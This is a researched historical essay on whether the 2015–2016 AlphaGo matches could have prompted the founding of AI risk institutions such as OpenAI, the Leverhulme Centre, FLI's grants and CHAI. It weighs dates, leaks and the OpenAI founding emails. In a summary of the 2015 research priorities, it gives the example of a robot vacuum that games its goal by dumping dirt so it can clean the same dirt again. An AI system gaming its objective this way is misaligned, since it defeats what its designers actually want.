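# AI risk institutions founded in 2015 and 2016 and the dates of the AlphaGo matches

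## The two AlphaGo matches and when the results became known

DeepMind, a London artificial intelligence (AI) company that Google bought in 2014, developed AlphaGo, a computer program that plays the board game Go. In October 2015 AlphaGo beat the European champion, Fan Hui, and became the first program to win a match against a professional player. In March 2016 it beat Lee Sedol of South Korea, the leading player of the previous decade.

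Several AI risk institutions appeared over roughly the same period, from January 2015 to late 2016. These were organisations, funding programmes or research teams whose stated purpose was to reduce harm from advanced AI. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, held a conference and circulated an open letter. OpenAI and the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, led by Cambridge academics, were founded. Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker now called Coefficient Giving, decided to prioritise AI risk. Stuart Russell set up the Center for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence at the University of California, Berkeley, and both DeepMind and OpenAI hired safety researchers.

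Institutions founded around the time of the AlphaGo matches may already have been in preparation, since an institution usually takes months to plan and fund. The overlap in time is therefore not enough to show that AlphaGo prompted the foundings. DeepMind also kept the Fan Hui result secret for nearly sixteen weeks, so a difference of a few weeks can determine whether a founder could have heard of a match.

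### Why Go was hard, and how AlphaGo played it

In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a board, each trying to capture the other's stones and surround empty space. The rules are simple, but there are too many possible games for a program to work through them all. Silver and Hassabis (2016), in *AlphaGo*, DeepMind's announcement of the first victory, put the search space at more than a googol (a 1 followed by 100 zeros) times that of chess. Before AlphaGo, the best Go programs played only as well as amateurs.

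Estimates of when a computer would beat a top player varied a little. Silver and Hassabis cited expert predictions of at least another ten years. Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's co-founder and chief executive, told reporters five or ten years, according to Rosen's *Machine trumps man in strategy game Go*. DeepMind had an interest in a long estimate because it made the achievement look larger, but there is some independent support for one. Jon Diamond, president of the British Go Association and a computer Go researcher some forty years earlier, had also expected to wait at least five to ten years, as he explained in the association's *Computer beats Go professional in a five game whitewash* (2016).

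AlphaGo combined two neural networks (programs that learn patterns from examples) with a method of looking ahead:

- The policy network predicts the next move. DeepMind trained it on 30 million moves from games between human experts, until it predicted the human's move 57% of the time. The previous record was 44%. The network then improved by trial and error over thousands of games of self-play.
- The value network estimates, from the position on the board, which side will win. DeepMind trained it on games of self-play.
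- A technique called Monte Carlo tree search plays out many simulated continuations of the game. The policy network limits the search to promising moves, and the value network judges positions without playing every line to the end. AlphaGo then chooses the move that did best in the simulations.

This system, running on a single machine, won 499 of 500 games against the strongest rival programs. In *AlphaGo, Ten Years Later*, Dean (2026) describes its components as fairly standard and familiar to students in the reinforcement learning class Dean teaches at Cornell. A specialist could have known most of them, and drawn conclusions about where AI was heading, before AlphaGo played anyone.

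### The Fan Hui match, 5–9 October 2015

DeepMind invited Fan Hui, a 2-dan professional and three-time European champion, to its London office. The referee was Toby Manning, treasurer of the British Go Association. In *AlphaGo v Fan Hui match*, Manning recalls that Diamond telephoned to ask if he was free that week but would not say why. DeepMind told him what the job was only after he had signed a non-disclosure agreement.

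Fan Hui and AlphaGo played on an ordinary board. Aja Huang, a DeepMind employee and strong amateur player, placed AlphaGo's stones and entered Fan Hui's replies into the computer. They played five formal games in the mornings and five informal games in the afternoons. In the formal games, each side had one hour, followed by three countdown periods of 30 seconds. The informal games used only the countdown periods. AlphaGo won all five formal games. The total usually given for the week is eight wins out of ten for AlphaGo, with Fan Hui winning two of the informal games. Manning's report covers only the morning games.

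The score makes the match sound more one-sided than it was. AlphaGo won the first game by a point and a half, and Manning thought Fan Hui had thrown away a good position in another. Manning's report ends with the impressions of Hajin Lee, a Korean professional and secretary general of the International Go Federation, who had gone through the records of the first four games. AlphaGo seemed to Lee to be stronger than Fan Hui (it was hard to judge by how much), but probably not yet strong enough to beat the world's top professionals. Even an expert who learned the result early and studied the games could therefore reasonably believe that the top human players were still ahead.

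### Who knew before 27 January 2016

The Fan Hui result became public on 27 January 2016, when *Nature* published DeepMind's paper on AlphaGo. Silver and Hassabis posted their announcement the same day, and Huang (2016) told the computer Go mailing list in a message titled *Mastering the Game of Go with Deep Neural Networks and Tree Search*. A few groups of people knew about the match before then.

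DeepMind's AlphaGo team knew the result, as did Fan Hui, Manning and any colleagues at DeepMind and Google whom the team told. Diamond knew in advance that something was planned for that week, although *Special Computer Go insert covering the AlphaGo v Fan Hui match* (Diamond and Manning, 2016) makes clear that the association had no official part in the event. *Nature*'s editors and reviewers had to read the paper before it could appear, so they learned the result at some point in the sixteen weeks after the match ended on 9 October.

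More people learned the news as publication approached. In *8 years later*, Lee remembers receiving Google's invitation before the Seoul match became public and taking it for a casual experiment. Hajin Lee commented on the games for Manning's report. *Nature* interviewed Manning in the week before publication, other journalists spoke to Diamond and Hajin Lee in the days around it, and Hassabis held a news conference in London on 26 January. Some reporters therefore had the news a few days early.

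Not all of the paper's authors worked at Google when it came out. The University of Toronto's *Google DeepMind's AlphaGo* lists Ilya Sutskever, by then research director at OpenAI, as one of them. It is unclear whether OpenAI's founders heard the result early, because being an author does not show when Sutskever learned of the match or whom he told.

### What outsiders could have guessed

Hassabis dropped hints during 2015, and some of them were broad. On 19 February he gave a talk in Cambridge. Charles Matthews, who had taught him Go when he was an undergraduate there, was in the audience and wrote about it on a Go players' forum the next day. According to Matthews (2015), in *Go and AI*, Hassabis expected Go to be a solved problem, in AI terms, by about 2016. DeepMind apparently already had a program at about Matthews's own level, which was that of a strong amateur. Matthews later explained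 that "solved" was his wording, and that he took the claim to mean the level Deep Blue had reached in chess. (Deep Blue was the IBM computer that beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997.)

Most replies were sceptical. One player offered to bet "a few grand" against the prediction. Another wrote that anyone who made such statements about 2016 did not know what they were talking about. But a third described how a neural network could supply candidate moves to a Monte Carlo search, and thought this might produce a program of professional strength. DeepMind built something close to this. Both the forecast and this rough outline of the method were on the forum some eight months before the match.

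The next hint came on 21 October, twelve days after Fan Hui's last game, when Hassabis gave an interview to Dario De Toffoli, an old friend from games tournaments. In *Transcript of Demis Hassabis Interview with Dario De Toffoli* (De Toffoli, 2015), the interviewer suggests that there may be a surprise about Go. Hassabis agrees, and says that in a few months there will be "quite a big surprise".

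The remark reached the press a month later, when Mark Bergen of the technology site Re/code reported on 20 November that Hassabis had hinted his team had cracked the game. The British Go Association's *Go is the Game Machines Can’t Beat* pointed its members to the article. The American Go E-Journal's *Google’s Artificial Intelligence Whiz Hints He’s Cracked Go* (2015) followed on 24 November, attributing the remark to an interview with the Royal Society and adding the words "I can't talk about it yet". The question and answer closely match those in De Toffoli's transcript, so there was probably only one interview, whose source was later confused.

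None of this gave away the result. On 25 November Anders Kierulf, the developer of a commercial Go program, compared what he knew of the efforts at Facebook and Google in *Go at Facebook* (Kierulf, 2015). Facebook's researchers had already published a paper on their work, but he had "just a hint" from Hassabis about Google's. If a specialist knew no more than that seven weeks after the match, the secret seems to have been kept fairly well. It is still possible that somebody at DeepMind told a friend. But anyone who argues that an outsider acted on the Fan Hui result before 27 January needs evidence of how that person learned of it, and a hint that DeepMind was making progress is not enough.

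### The Lee Sedol match, 9–15 March 2016

The second match, against Lee Sedol in Seoul in March, was public from the start. DeepMind announced it on 27 January, together with the Fan Hui result, and streamed the games live. The prize was $1 million. Each player had two hours per game, then three countdown periods of 60 seconds.

| Game | Date in Seoul | Winner |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 March 2016 | AlphaGo |
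| 2 | 10 March 2016 | AlphaGo |
| 3 | 12 March 2016 | AlphaGo |
| 4 | 13 March 2016 | Lee Sedol |
| 5 | 15 March 2016 | AlphaGo |

*AlphaGo's ultimate challenge* (Hassabis, 2016) gives these results. AlphaGo secured the match by winning the third game, on 12 March. American sources may give dates a day earlier, because play began at 1pm in Seoul, when it was still the previous evening in New York and California. The first game, played on 9 March in Seoul, was therefore on 8 March for American viewers.

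The Seoul match settled the point Hajin Lee had doubted. It also reached a far larger public, with more than 200 million people watching, according to Google DeepMind. Someone who didn't follow Go, or who had missed the January announcement, could easily have first heard of AlphaGo that week.

### Three kinds of date

The founding of an institution does not happen on a single day, and the following dates can be many months apart:

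- The **announcement date** is the day on which an organisation, grant or priority became public. It is usually the easiest to find.
- The **decision date** is the day on which the people in charge committed themselves to the step. Often the evidence gives only a range, such as "after the application arrived and before the award letter".
- The **opening date** is the day on which the organisation began work.

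Only the date of the decision to found an institution bears directly on what caused the founding. An AlphaGo match is a possible cause only if the people who made that decision could have known about the match beforehand.

| When the founders or funders decided | Fan Hui match | Lee Sedol match |
|---|---|---|
| Before 5 October 2015 | Not a possible cause | Not a possible cause |
| 5 October 2015 to 26 January 2016 | Possible only if the deciders had inside knowledge | Not a possible cause |
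| 27 January to 8 March 2016 | Possible cause | Not a possible cause, although people knew it was coming |
| From 9 March 2016 | Possible cause | Possible cause, with the final score from 15 March |

When a decision date is known only as a range and the latest day in that range falls before a match, the match can be ruled out as an influence on the decision. If the range crosses one of the boundaries, the question stays open until a letter, minutes or a grant paper narrows the range.

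**Example – a research centre that appears after Seoul (invented)**

A university announces a new Centre for Safe Machines on 2 May 2016, seven weeks after the last game of Lee Sedol's match against AlphaGo in Seoul. The press coverage mentions AlphaGo. The first staff arrive in October. Based on the announcement date, either AlphaGo match could have led to the centre, and the Seoul match looks like the natural explanation.

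According to the papers of the foundation that funded the centre, two professors applied for the money in June 2015. The trustees approved the grant on 12 November 2015, and the university spent the winter working on the contract and choosing a director. The Lee Sedol match took place after the vote, so it could not have influenced the decision. The Fan Hui match could have done so only if a trustee had heard the secret result in the five weeks after that match. Neither match can explain why the professors applied, because both took place after June.

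Suppose that the trustees had paid for a two-year pilot in November, then extended it to ten years in April 2016. The Lee Sedol match still could not have caused them to fund the pilot, but it could have caused the extension and so affected the centre's eventual size.

### Why a possible cause may not be an actual one

The March 2016 match had an audience of 200 million, so almost anyone who set up an AI organisation later that year could have known about AlphaGo. That doesn't show that the match influenced them. The founders may have settled on their plans before the match and been waiting for money, or they may have followed the games without changing their plans.

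AlphaGo was one product of rapid progress in several areas of machine learning, and that progress may also have prompted the founding of these institutions. In February 2015 *Nature* published DeepMind's work on a program that learned to play old video games, such as Space Invaders, from the pixels on the screen. A donor who was alarmed by that result and took a year to find a suitable project would have made a grant in early 2016, after the Fan Hui match but not because of it.

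To show that AlphaGo was a cause, one would want to know what the founders would have done without it. The best evidence is a document from the time in which they give the match as a reason, or a plan that visibly changed in size or timing after they heard the result. Later recollections deserve some weight, but less, because AlphaGo has become a landmark in the usual history of the field. *From games to biology and beyond* (Hassabis, 2026), for example, presents it as the herald of AI's modern era. A founder looking back after ten years may therefore give the match a role in the decision that it did not have.

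Failing the test is more conclusive than passing it, because a decision made in the summer of 2015 cannot have been a response to either match. It could still have been a response to DeepMind's work on Go if the person who made it had heard Hassabis speak in Cambridge that February and, unlike most of the players on the forum, believed him.

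## What the public announcement dates show

The decision to found an institution cannot have come after its public announcement. An announcement before 5 October 2015 is therefore enough to rule out both AlphaGo matches as influences on that decision. A later announcement is less conclusive, because the decision may have been made well before it.

The table groups the announcements into three periods. If an announcement came before a match, the table counts the days until the first game, and if it came after, the days since the last game.

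| Period | Announcement | Date | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the Fan Hui match | FLI open letter | 11 January 2015 | 267 days before the first Fan Hui game |
| Between the Fan Hui match and disclosure | Leverhulme Centre | 3 December 2015 | 55 days after the last Fan Hui game, 55 before disclosure |
| Between the Fan Hui match and disclosure | OpenAI | 11 December 2015 | 63 days after the last Fan Hui game, 47 before disclosure |
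| After disclosure | Open Philanthropy's AI priority | 29 April 2016, with the full argument on 6 May | 45 and 52 days after the last Lee Sedol game |
| After disclosure | CHAI | 29 August 2016 | 167 days after the last Lee Sedol game |
| All three periods | Safety researchers at DeepMind and OpenAI | January 2015 or earlier to late 2016 | A range, with no single figure |

The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER), a Cambridge research centre that helped to develop the Leverhulme proposal, announced the new centre on 3 December 2015 in a press release, *Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence* (CSER, 2015). OpenAI (2015) posted its introduction on 11 December, and *Elon Musk, Amazon Create Artificial Intelligence Research Center* (Higginbotham, 2015) reported the launch the same evening. The Lee Sedol match came later, so it cannot have caused either founding. The Fan Hui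 match could have done so only through someone who knew about the match while it was still secret, and only if preparations were not already too far along by October.

OpenAI's founders mentioned chess but not Go in their announcement. They used chess as an old example of a task whose solution turned out to be less general than people had hoped. Their examples of recent progress were image recognition, machine translation and speech recognition. The omission of Go is weak evidence that it played no part in OpenAI's founding, since anyone who knew about Fan Hui's defeat would have had to keep quiet about it.

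On 29 April, Karnofsky (2016) wrote in *Our Progress in 2015 and Plans for 2016* that potential risks from advanced AI would be a major priority for Open Philanthropy that year. He made the case for this choice a week later in *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. The University of California, Berkeley, announced CHAI at the end of August. Everyone involved could have known about both AlphaGo matches by the time of these announcements, so the dates don't show whether the matches influenced either organization's plans.

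The laboratory hires need a date range because companies rarely announce when they hire individual researchers. The range begins with Laurent Orseau, who was on Google's staff by 11 January 2015 and later published safety research at DeepMind, though Google may not have hired him to do that research. Other safety researchers joined the two laboratories as late as the end of 2016, so each hire needs a separate date.

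### The Puerto Rico conference

FLI is the only case that the announcement date alone settles. The institute dates from 2014. In 2015 it added a conference, an open letter and a research grants programme, and it had announced all three by 1 July.

The conference, "The Future of AI: Opportunities and Challenges", took place in San Juan, Puerto Rico, at the start of January. In its review of the year, the Future of Life Institute reported that about 80 AI researchers, industry leaders and experts in economics, law and ethics attended. Their task was to identify research that would help society gain the benefits of AI while avoiding the pitfalls. The organisers admitted no media and promised not to share anyone's remarks without permission.

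All three founders of DeepMind, Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman, sat on the conference's eleven-member scientific organising committee, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI safety conference in Puerto Rico* (2015). On Sunday 4 January Hassabis spoke in a session on how and when researchers might create human-level AI. Later that day Elon Musk spoke in a session on whether an "intelligence explosion", in which AI rapidly improves itself, was science or fiction.

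Hassabis may have talked about Go at the conference. Roughly six weeks later, he told a Cambridge audience that he expected a solution by about 2016. The conference page links to slides from the other two speakers in his session but none from him, and the confidentiality rule would have kept his remarks out of the press. He could at most have described a project in progress, because the first game against a professional was still nine months away.

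The list of people in the conference photograph includes many who later appear in connection with the other institutions:

- Musk and Ilya Sutskever, who became co-chair and research director of OpenAI
- Huw Price, who became director of the Leverhulme Centre
- Stuart Russell, who went on to lead CHAI
- Howie Lempel, who already worked on Open Philanthropy's grants, and Daniel Dewey and Luke Muehlhauser, whom Open Philanthropy later hired.

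These people were therefore discussing the risks of advanced AI together well before AlphaGo played Fan Hui, so the conference, like AlphaGo, is a possible cause of the later foundings. But it may have had little effect on them, because the organisers presumably invited them for their existing interest in the subject.

### What the letter asked for

The open letter is only a few paragraphs long. Its signatories recommended more research on making AI systems "robust and beneficial" and summed up the aim as "our AI systems must do what we want them to do". They did not ask anyone to slow down or stop, which may help explain why the heads of several AI laboratories signed it.

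The detail is in an attached document on research priorities, which its authors drafted with input from the people at the conference. Russell, Dewey and Tegmark (2016), in *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence*, divide the work into short-term and long-term questions. The short-term ones include which jobs machines will take over, who is liable when a self-driving car crashes, and whether autonomous weapons can comply with humanitarian law. For computer scientists there are four problems:

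- **Verification:** how to prove that a system satisfies its formal requirements.
- **Validity:** how to make sure that a system which meets those requirements does not behave badly anyway. The authors' example is a robot vacuum cleaner with instructions to clean up as much dirt as possible. It can score well by emptying its container onto the floor and cleaning up the same dirt again. A better requirement would be a clean floor.
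- **Security:** how to prevent outsiders from manipulating the system.
- **Control:** how people can keep meaningful control of a system once it is running, and correct it if they built it wrongly.

The long-term questions concern systems that might surpass people at most cognitive tasks. One is how to verify a system that rewrites itself, perhaps many times. This is hard partly because Gödel's incompleteness theorem limits how far a formal system can show that a similar system is reliable. Russell and his co-authors argued that a non-negligible probability of such machines was enough to justify a modest investment, as with insuring a house against fire, but they did not claim that the machines were close.

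The signatories also said the research was timely because of progress in speech recognition, image classification, autonomous vehicles, machine translation, walking robots and question-answering systems. CSER's executive director, Ó hÉigeartaigh (2015), explained the timing similarly in *The Future of Artificial Intelligence*, crediting deep learning and other statistical methods, with image and speech recognition among his examples. Neither list includes a game. So the people behind the letter had reasons for concern that did not depend on Go, and some of them were involved in the institutions that came later.

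### Who signed, and when

More than 70 researchers had signed the letter by the day it became public. CSER's *Open Letter for Robust AI Research* (2015), dated 11 January, names all three DeepMind founders among them, along with Musk, Russell, Stephen Hawking and the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom. One week later the letter had over 4,000 signatories, according to the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots' *Artificial intelligence research call*. The total has since passed 11,000.

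The early list matters because FLI's present one does not date the signatures. The Future of Life Institute's *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015) includes Yann LeCun, Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, Sutskever (then at Google) and Jen-Hsun Huang, the chief executive of Nvidia, among its signatories, but does not show the week or month in which each of them signed. The early list does show that DeepMind's founders publicly supported research on AI safety almost nine months before their program played Fan Hui.

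### Musk's gift and the first grants

On 15 January, four days after the letter, Musk announced that he would give FLI $10 million for research on keeping AI beneficial. That was 263 days before the first Fan Hui game. Engadget's *Elon Musk donates $10M to keep AI from going full Skynet* (2015) and CSER (2015) reported it that day.

FLI's review of 2015 places the announcement ten days earlier, at the end of the conference. Both accounts may be right if Musk told the participants first and the public later. In a statement reprinted in Robohub's *Elon Musk donates $10M to keep AI beneficial* (2015), Musk gave his reason: "Here are all these leading AI researchers saying that AI safety is important". He said he agreed with them and was therefore committing the money. His explanation dates from the day of the gift and refers to the letter, which is evidence that many other foundings lack.

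FLI ran the grants round on a schedule it had fixed by early 2015:

| Step | Date in 2015 |
|---|---|
| Applications opened | 22 January |
| Initial proposals due | 1 March |
| Full proposals due | 17 May |
| FLI named the winners | 1 July |
| Most projects to begin | By September |

FLI chose 37 teams from nearly 300 applicants to share about $7 million over up to three years. Musk supplied roughly $6 million of this and Open Philanthropy most of the rest. *New International Grants Program Jump-Starts Research to Ensure AI Remains Beneficial* (Kumar, 2015) lists some of the projects. Researchers at Berkeley, Oxford and elsewhere would study how AI systems can learn people's preferences by observing their behaviour. Manuela Veloso of Carnegie Mellon University would work on systems that explain their decisions, and Benja Fallenstein of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute would work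 on keeping a superintelligent system's interests in line with human values.

One grant paid for a new institution, the Strategic AI Research Centre, under Bostrom and Ó hÉigeartaigh. Oxford Martin School's *Musk aims to save world from evil AI* reports that the grant was $1.5 million and that Oxford and Cambridge would run the centre together. The centre doesn't have its own row in the table, but FLI announced the grant 96 days before the first Fan Hui game, so AlphaGo's matches cannot have caused that founding either.

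The 1 July announcement left about $4 million of Musk's gift to be spent later on whichever areas looked most promising. FLI could have taken AlphaGo into account when it spent that money, but neither match could have influenced the creation of the programme, which came before both.

### How dates go wrong

Some disagreements between sources are harmless, such as whether the letter dates from 11 or 12 January. *AI Leaders Sign Open Letter* (Galef, 2015), FLI's news item, supports the 11th, as does CSER. The 11th was a Sunday, and the later date probably comes from press coverage, since at least one report is dated Monday the 12th.

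Sources give three different sets of dates for the conference. FLI gives 2–5 January, the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots 2–4 January, and the Future of Humanity Institute (2015), Bostrom's research group at Oxford, 3–5 January. The programme explains most of the difference. It had a welcome reception on the evening of Friday the 2nd, then talks from Saturday until lunch on Monday the 5th. Leaving out the reception would give a start date of the 3rd, and leaving out the final morning would give an end date of the 4th. The letter and the match were 267 days apart, so a day or two makes no difference to the sorting.

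A publication date that is months late is another matter. Several pages about FLI's work in early 2015 carry dates from after the Fan Hui match:

| Page | Date on the page | Date of the event | Where the wrong date would put it |
|---|---|---|---|
| FLI conference page | 12 October 2015 | 2–5 January 2015 | 3 days after the last Fan Hui game |
| FLI page on a workshop at Google | 12 October 2015 | 29 June 2015 | 3 days after the last Fan Hui game |
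| FLI open letter | 28 October 2015 | 11 January 2015 | 19 days after the last Fan Hui game |
| FLI grants announcement | 28 October 2015 | 1 July 2015 | 19 days after the last Fan Hui game |
| Letter as printed in *AI Magazine* | 31 December 2015 | 11 January 2015 | 83 days after the last Fan Hui game |
| FLI list of signatories | 3 February 2016 | 11 January 2015 | 7 days after disclosure |

The October dates probably come from a change of website. FLI launched a new version of its site by October 2015, and staff may have copied older pages across without keeping their original dates. FLI has not explained the dates, but copying would be consistent with four pages about different months having only two dates between them, and with two of those pages giving the author only as "admin".

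The October dates are wrong. The grants announcement is dated "July 1, 2015" at the top of its text, and *And the winners are…* (Tegmark, 2015), a second FLI post about the same 37 teams, also has the July date. The conference programme begins on "Friday January 2", and 2 January was a Friday in 2015. The clearest evidence is that other organisations were writing about the letter and counting its signatures that January.

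The problem largely doesn't affect Musk's gift. *Elon Musk donates $10M to our research program* (Galef, 2015), FLI's item about the gift, is dated 22 January 2015, which is a week late but still long before the match. However, the grants announcement quotes Musk as committing the money "today", and a hurried reader could take that to mean 28 October, the date at the top of the page.

The error in the letter's date could do the most damage, because it would support a plausible but false story. DeepMind's founders had signed the open letter about AI safety by 11 January 2015, months before AlphaGo beat a professional. On 28 October, nineteen days after the match, they knew about the win and almost nobody outside the company did, so signing then would have looked like a response to it.

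*Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (Russell, Dietterich, Horvitz and colleagues, 2015) reprinted the letter in the last *AI Magazine* issue of the year, so the date there is the reprint's. FLI kept adding names to the list of signatories, so a date on that page may only show when somebody last changed it. Depending on which page a reader uses, the same letter could fall in any of the three periods.

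Reposts cause similar problems with dates in 2016. Lifeboat Foundation's *More Concern From Silicon Valley Donors About the Risks of Artificial Intelligence* (2016), which mentions Open Philanthropy's grant towards the launch of CHAI, is dated 8 October, but it copies an article published on 14 September. The copy of Karnofsky's May essay on Coefficient Giving's website has no date, and the 6 May date comes from an old index of Open Philanthropy posts.

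The University of Cambridge (2015) dated its release on the Leverhulme Centre "Thu, 03/12/2015", meaning 3 December. An American could read this as 12 March, nearly seven months before the Fan Hui match, and wrongly conclude that AlphaGo had nothing to do with the centre. The weekday does not settle the date, because both dates fell on a Thursday. CSER's copy of the release spells out the month, which removes the ambiguity.

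## Letters and grant papers behind OpenAI and the Leverhulme Centre

OpenAI and the Leverhulme Centre were both announced in December 2015, while the Fan Hui match was still secret. The match could have influenced either founding only if some of the founders or funders had heard the result before they decided.

OpenAI's founders discussed their plans by email, and a lawsuit later made many of those emails public. No such correspondence has become public for the Leverhulme Centre, but the Leverhulme Trust, the British charity that funded it, chose the centre through an open competition and wrote about the competition in its newsletters.

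### How the OpenAI emails became public

In 2015 Sam Altman ran Y Combinator (YC), a Californian firm that invests in start-ups. He founded OpenAI that year with Elon Musk, Greg Brockman, Ilya Sutskever and several other researchers and engineers. Musk left in 2018. *Elon Musk accuses Google co-founder of loving robots as much as people* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that Musk sued OpenAI in 2024, accusing it of betraying its founding mission as a non-profit.

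OpenAI posted some of the early emails in 2024. More came out as exhibits when Musk's case against OpenAI went to trial in Oakland, California, in April 2026. Field summarises the exhibits one by one in *All the evidence unveiled so far in Musk v. Altman*. The advisory jury sided with OpenAI. The judge accepted its verdict and dismissed Musk's claims, according to KTVU's *Live updates*.

The verdict has no bearing on AlphaGo, but the dispute was about what OpenAI had promised to be, and that affects how far one can trust the selection of emails. Neither side had a reason to hide a remark about Go, or much reason to produce one. The founders could therefore have mentioned the match in an unpublished email, or in one of their phone calls.

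### The plan of May and June 2015

Altman wrote to Musk on the evening of 25 May 2015, 133 days before the first Fan Hui game. He thought that almost definitely no one could stop humanity from developing AI, and that if it was going to happen anyway, it would be "good for someone other than Google to do it first". He asked whether YC should start a "Manhattan Project for AI", which he thought could attract many of the fifty or so best people in the field. He suggested that a non-profit could hold the technology on the world's behalf, while the staff earned what they might at a successful start-up. Musk replied two hours later that it was probably worth a conversation.

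A month later, on 24 June, Altman sent a plan in five parts:

- The laboratory would try to create the first general AI and use it for "individual empowerment", with safety as a "first-class requirement".
- It would start with seven to ten people, in a spare YC building in Mountain View.
- A foundation would own the technology. Where its proper use was not obvious, five people would decide: Altman, Musk, Bill Gates, Pierre Omidyar and Dustin Moskovitz. Researchers would receive a salary and shares in YC's start-ups, so that their profits did not depend on what they built.
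- Musk would help with more than governance, perhaps by visiting once a month, or at least by supporting the project in public.
- Altman would wait until the laboratory was under way before releasing a letter on regulation, which Musk need not sign.

Musk answered that night: "Agree on all". AlphaGo's first game against Fan Hui was still 103 days away, so the match could not have led the two men to this plan.

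The June email exchange establishes the date of the idea and of an agreement in principle, but Musk had committed neither money nor time at that point. The binding steps came in the autumn, several of them after the match.

### From October to the announcement

| Date in 2015 | Step | Distance from the Fan Hui match |
|---|---|---|
| 25 May | Altman proposes the project to Musk | 133 days before the first game |
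| 24 June | Musk agrees to the five-part plan | 103 days before the first game |
| October, day not given | Altman and Musk discuss money and a safety board | Before, during or after |
| 20 November | Altman proposes a board of himself, Musk and Sutskever | 42 days after the last game |
| 22 November | Brockman reports on job offers; Musk asks for a $1 billion commitment | 44 days after the last game |
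| 8 December | OpenAI files its articles of incorporation | 60 days after the last game |
| 11 December | Sutskever gives his word; OpenAI goes public | 63 days after the last game |

The October exchange is the hardest to date, since it could have taken place on any day that month. By Field's account, Altman suggested starting with a $100 million commitment from Musk and asked if he could donate another $30 million over five years. Altman hoped to have Gates "locked down next week" but doubted that Mark Zuckerberg would give, because Facebook had its own AI laboratory. He also wanted a safety board to hold a "second key" for releasing anything dangerous, with himself and Musk as its first members. Musk wanted to settle governance first because he did not want to fund something that went in the wrong direction. Fundraising on this scale had presumably begun some time before the exchange.

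On 20 November Altman described the planned organization as "YC AI", a non-profit whose bylaws would require the board's consent to release any technology that might compromise human safety. Musk replied that it should be independent of YC but have YC's support.

Brockman was recruiting, and on 22 November he sent Musk an early draft of the announcement and the template for the first official offers. The template offered a salary of $175,000 and a 0.25% share in each group of start-ups that YC funded while the researcher was there. Brockman hoped the laboratory would enter the field as a neutral group and turn the discussion towards "humanity winning" rather than any one company.

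OpenAI was still recruiting in the hours before its announcement, which was due at 1.30pm on 11 December. That morning Altman told Musk he had just heard that DeepMind would make "massive counteroffers" to everyone at OpenAI the next day. DeepMind's people were apparently cornering recruits that week at NIPS, the main machine learning conference. Altman wanted to raise everyone's pay by $100,000 to $200,000 a year. Musk asked whether Sutskever had definitely said yes, and Altman reported at 12.15pm that Sutskever had just given his word.

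By then OpenAI had nine founding researchers and engineers, including Sutskever and Brockman, in line with the seven to ten Altman had planned for in June. The mission, the non-profit form and the concern with safety were also largely unchanged since June. OpenAI's independence from YC and the size of the financial commitment were new.

### Getting there before Google

Altman gave Google as the reason in his first email, and both he and Musk brought up Google again in court eleven years later. Musk testified about a 2015 argument with Google co-founder Larry Page, who had predicted that AI would bring utopia. When Musk worried that Page was not taking the risks seriously, Page called him a "specieist", meaning someone who favours humans over digital forms of life. Musk told the court that OpenAI existed because of that remark. He also said that Google had all the money, computers and talent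 at the time (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026).

Musk's testimony needs some caution because he was the plaintiff, and a founding story about safety helped his case. OpenAI's lead lawyer told the jury that Musk had lost a power struggle and was nursing "sour grapes". The correspondence begins with a proposal from Altman, so the quarrel with Page is a better explanation for why Musk agreed than for where the project came from. To explain his agreement, the quarrel would have to have happened before 24 June, but Roytburg gives only the year.

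The two opponents agree on the main point, though. Altman's email of May 2015 expresses the same worry about Google, and it is better evidence than either man's testimony because he wrote it long before he had any reason to shape the story for a jury.

Altman's own testimony makes it harder to credit AlphaGo with prompting OpenAI's founding. He said he almost did not start OpenAI because he thought Google was so far ahead, according to ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates* (2026). News that DeepMind had beaten a Go professional would have made Google look even further ahead. If Altman had heard it in October, it might equally have spurred him on or persuaded him to give up.

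### Who at OpenAI could have known about the match

Any leak most likely came through Sutskever. He worked at Google until he joined OpenAI, and the *Nature* paper by David Silver, Aja Huang and their colleagues credits him as one of twelve people who designed and trained AlphaGo's neural networks. In 2008 he and Vinod Nair had published a paper on imitating expert Go players with neural networks, and in 2015 he, Huang, Silver and Chris Maddison published another on choosing Go moves.

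*Nature* received the paper on 11 November 2015 and accepted it on 5 January 2016. Authors normally read and approve a paper before it is submitted, so Sutskever had probably learned the result by 11 November. Altman proposed him for OpenAI's board nine days after that date.

At least one of OpenAI's founders therefore probably knew about the match before the laboratory existed. He may not have told the others, since the result was his employer's unpublished research and DeepMind had made an effort to keep it quiet. He could have taken part in every discussion about salaries and bylaws without revealing it.

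Musk could have learned the result through his own contacts. He had met Hassabis at the Puerto Rico conference in January 2015, and he knew Page, who was well placed to hear of a success at a company Google owned. News reports have long described Musk as an early investor in DeepMind, but Google's purchase of the company in 2014 would have ended his stake and any right to an investor's reports. None of the published emails or reported testimony suggests that he learned of the result.

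The recruits were another possible channel. In a later list of salaries for comparison, Brockman noted that "John", probably the founding researcher John Schulman, had received an offer of $250,000 a year from DeepMind. Someone negotiating for a job there might well hear what its staff were excited about. So might the recruits whom DeepMind's people approached at NIPS, although OpenAI had already filed its articles of incorporation by that week.

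Any of the founders could also have read Re/code's report that Hassabis had hinted at a breakthrough in Go, which appeared on 20 November, the same day Altman wrote about the board. But they could not have learned from it that AlphaGo had beaten a professional, and journalists still treated Go as unsolved. In the week before OpenAI's launch, *Wired* described two companies competing to solve the game, according to American Go E-Journal's *Google and Facebook Race to Solve Go* (13 December 2015).

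### Musk's change of pace in November

Musk's actions in late November could support the argument for a leak. He had seemed content to stay in the background, but he now told Altman that he would have to "bite the bullet" and admit real involvement, even if it left less time for SpaceX and Tesla, because he "can't be lukewarm about this". He wrote that if AI was potentially the biggest near-term threat to human existence, his actions should follow his beliefs. He offered OpenAI data from Tesla's cars. On 22 November he raised the commitment they would announce from $100 million to $1 billion and promised to cover whatever others did not provide.

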